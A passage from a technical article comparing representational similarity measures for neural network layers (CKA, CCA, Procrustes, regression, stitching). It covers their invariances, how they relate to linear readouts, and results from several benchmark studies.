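| CCA, mean correlation | all invertible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

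Godfrey and colleagues adapted Procrustes and CKA to the symmetries of ReLU layers. Linear CKA compares two inputs by the dot product of their activations, which multiplies the two activations of each neuron and adds up the products. Their version uses the largest product instead of the sum. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the largest product, but a rotation generally does. For example, if two inputs both have the activations (1, 0), the sum and the maximum are both 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both inputs are at (0.71, 0.71), so the sum is still 1 but the maximum is 0.5.

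They also found evidence that such strict measures suit some layers better than others. In a ResNet-50 with ReLU, rotating the axes reduced the share of units that responded to a recognisable concept. In a modified ResNet-50 and in ConvNeXt, neither of which applies a nonlinear function at the point they examined, rotation did not reduce that share. A measure that matches neurons would therefore penalise rotations in those layers without good reason.

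### Predicting one layer from another, and stitching networks together

Linear regression measures how much of one layer's variance we can predict from the other. It ignores every invertible linear transformation of the layer we predict from, but only orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling of the layer we predict. The result depends on which layer we predict from. For example, X perfectly predicts a layer whose single neuron is u₂, but that layer predicts only 1% of the variance in X. This asymmetry is useful for finding out whether one layer contains another, but it means we can't treat the result as a distance.

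Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers freeze both networks, train only the map between them and measure how much accuracy the combined network loses. Godfrey and colleagues used stitching to join networks trained from different seeds. If the map can be any linear map, the test ignores any difference that a linear map can undo or that doesn't affect the later layers' output.

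Stitching differs from the other measures in that the task determines which directions matter, regardless of their variance. Suppose the later layers of a network receive X and use it only to separate dogs from cats. We could replace X with Y or W and lose nothing, but Z would be useless. If they only separate indoors from outdoors, Z and W would work and Y would not.

The choice of map determines how strict the test is. Godfrey and colleagues proved that a map between ReLU layers must allow at least reordering and positive rescaling of neurons to preserve accuracy, since equivalent networks can differ in exactly those ways. Other researchers have limited the map's rank or favored maps with few connections.

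Stitching can succeed even when two layers aren't equivalent, because the map can discard whatever the later layers don't need. Stitching can also show that one layer is better than another. Godfrey and colleagues cite earlier work in which the later layers of a weak network performed better when they received activations from a network trained on more data.

### What linear readouts can decode

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that CKA and CCA also measure how well the best linear readouts from two layers agree. A readout is a weighted sum of neurons, Xw, that approximates a target z with one number per input, such as 1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors. They chose the weights w that maximise

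zᵀXw/n − ½wᵀBw.

The first term increases as the readout agrees more with the target. The second penalizes the weights, and the matrix B determines which weights are penalized most. The best weights are B⁻¹Xᵀz/n, so the readout is Kz, where K = XB⁻¹Xᵀ/n. If K′ is the same matrix for a second layer, the dot product of the two readouts is zᵀKK′z. Averaging this over random targets, whose values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, gives tr(KK′).

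If B is the identity matrix, K is proportional to the Gram matrix, and normalising the average gives linear CKA. If B is the layer's covariance matrix, XᵀX/n, the result for layers of equal width is the mean squared canonical correlation. CKA therefore penalises large weights, while CCA penalises large outputs. Directions with low variance need large weights, so they contribute little to CKA.

For the target u₂, which separates indoors from outdoors, the readout from W is 10,000 times as strong as the one from X with CKA's penalty. With CCA's penalty, the two readouts are identical. The readout from Y is zero with either penalty. X and Y still have a CKA near 1 because the average depends almost entirely on the much stronger readouts of dogs versus cats.

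Random targets differ from those in most real tasks, where similar inputs often have the same label. Harvey and colleagues give a more general formula, tr(KMK′), where M is the average of zzᵀ over the targets of interest. I think this formula is the most useful part of their result for anyone with specific tasks in mind.

They also considered the worst case instead of the average, using the target on which the readouts agree least. But with fewer neurons than inputs, some target always has a readout of zero from one of the layers, so the worst case is never above zero. The worst case is informative only if we restrict the targets.

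For Procrustes, they proved bounds instead of an equality. Let D² be the average squared distance between the two readouts, and P the Procrustes distance between the layers after a normalisation that depends on B. If K and K′ both have a trace of 1, then

P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R,

where R is the effective number of directions in which K and K′ differ, and is at least 2. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the readouts are close on average. A large one doesn't guarantee that they are far apart, because R can be large.

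Two layers with no direction in common have a squared Procrustes distance of 2, the maximum. If each layer has a single direction, D² is also 2. If each has 50 equally strong directions, R is 100 and D² is only 0.04. With 50 directions, both layers' readouts of a random target are close to zero, and therefore close to each other. Linear CKA is 0 in both cases because it divides by the strength of the readouts.

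### Six tests of 24 measures

The benchmark *ReSi*, whose layer-order results appeared earlier, compares 24 measures using 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. It consists of six tests:

- Do networks with less similar representations differ more in accuracy?
- Do they differ more in their individual predictions?
- Does the measure separate networks trained on labels with different amounts of randomness?
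- Does it separate networks that relied to different degrees on a shortcut, an artificial feature that reveals the label?
- Does it separate networks trained with different amounts of data augmentation, or artificial changes to the training data?
- Are nearby layers more similar than distant ones?

The first two tests use networks that differ only in their seed. The next three use groups of five networks, and networks in the same group should be more similar to one another than to those in other groups. The table gives each measure's place among the 24 when they are ordered by median rank over all the tests in a domain.

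| Measure | Language | Vision | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Procrustes, layers scaled to length 1 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| SVCCA | 8 | 22 | 19 |
| One-to-one matching | 10 | 18 | 16 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Linear regression | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| PWCCA | 17 | 16 | 22 |
| Distance correlation | 2 | 2 | 3 |

No measure leads in every domain, but distance correlation comes closest. It works much like linear CKA but uses ordinary distances between inputs instead of squared ones, so very large distances have less influence.

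Even the best measures do poorly on some tests. Linear CKA got a perfect score of 1 for separating the shortcut groups on a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet-100. But it scored 0.38 on BERT models that classified film reviews, where no measure scored above 0.64.

Ignoring isotropic scaling can make a measure better or worse, depending on the question. Two versions of Procrustes show this effect in isolation, because they differ only in whether they first scale each layer to length 1. On BERT, the version that keeps the original size was much better at separating networks by how random their labels were, with a score of 0.86 compared with 0.49. On a graph network, the version that removes size was much better at reflecting differences in predictions, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with −0.18.

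*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) reruns part of the benchmark with a new version of CKA that considers only each input's nearest neighbours. The new measure did best on images, CKA with an RBF kernel clearly did best on text, and several measures based on close neighbours tied on graphs.

### Agreement with behaviour, and telling model families apart

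In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested whether models with similar representations also behave alike. They compared 19 vision models, including untrained copies of some, on 20 datasets, some with altered images, such as silhouettes, and others with new tasks, such as recognising flowers. For each model they trained a linear classifier, mostly on the second-to-last layer, and compared the classifiers' predictions and mistakes. They correlated these behavioural similarities with the representational similarity scores for the same pairs of models.

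In *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) instead asked which measures best separate families of models. They compared 35 vision models trained on the same ImageNet images and grouped them into families by architecture and training method. They measured separation with d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

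| Measure | Correlation with behaviour (Bo and colleagues) | Separation of families, d′ (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 | 2.96 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | 3.91 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.53 | 3.95 |
| Soft matching | – | 3.59 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 | 2.09 |
| CCA | 0.22 | – |
| PWCCA | – | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | – | 1.02 |

Measures that ignore all or most linear transformations did worst in both studies. Bo and colleagues suggest that regression is too flexible, since it can predict even an untrained network's activations well from a trained network's. The result for CCA is more surprising, because CCA measures what linear readouts have in common and the behaviour came from linear classifiers. One possible reason is that a classifier trained on limited data relies on high-variance directions, as the weight penalty in CKA implies. Another is chance similarity,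 if the layers had many neurons relative to the number of images.

The untrained models probably account for part of the high correlations, because they behave very differently from trained ones. Procrustes separated trained from untrained models with a d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested such coarse distinctions, so the results may not apply to two training runs of the same architecture.

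The two studies also use different criteria for a good measure. Bo and colleagues found that soft matching was best at telling architectures apart, with a d′ of 1.61, but that behaviour hardly distinguished them, with a d′ of only 0.61 for the best behavioural measure. A measure can therefore do well on a test like that of Wu and colleagues by detecting design differences that have little effect on what the models do. This sensitivity helps to classify models by origin but is a drawback when predicting their behaviour.

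Wu and colleagues also combined all seven of their measures, giving more weight to similarities that several measures supported. This raised d′ to 11.84. In the resulting map, most self-supervised models, which learn without labels, formed one group across architectures. The combined score sorts models well, but it has no known invariance, so a high value doesn't show what the models share.

These benchmarks support choosing a measure to suit the question, but they don't show that a measure succeeds because of its invariance. Linear CKA and Procrustes ignore the same transformations once the layers are scaled to length 1, yet they ranked first and seventh on language. The measures also differ in how they weight directions and in how researchers apply them. For example, Bo and colleagues calculated the Procrustes distance between whole layers, while Wu and colleagues rotated one layer onto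 the other and averaged the correlations of single neurons. Their Procrustes results therefore come from different scores.
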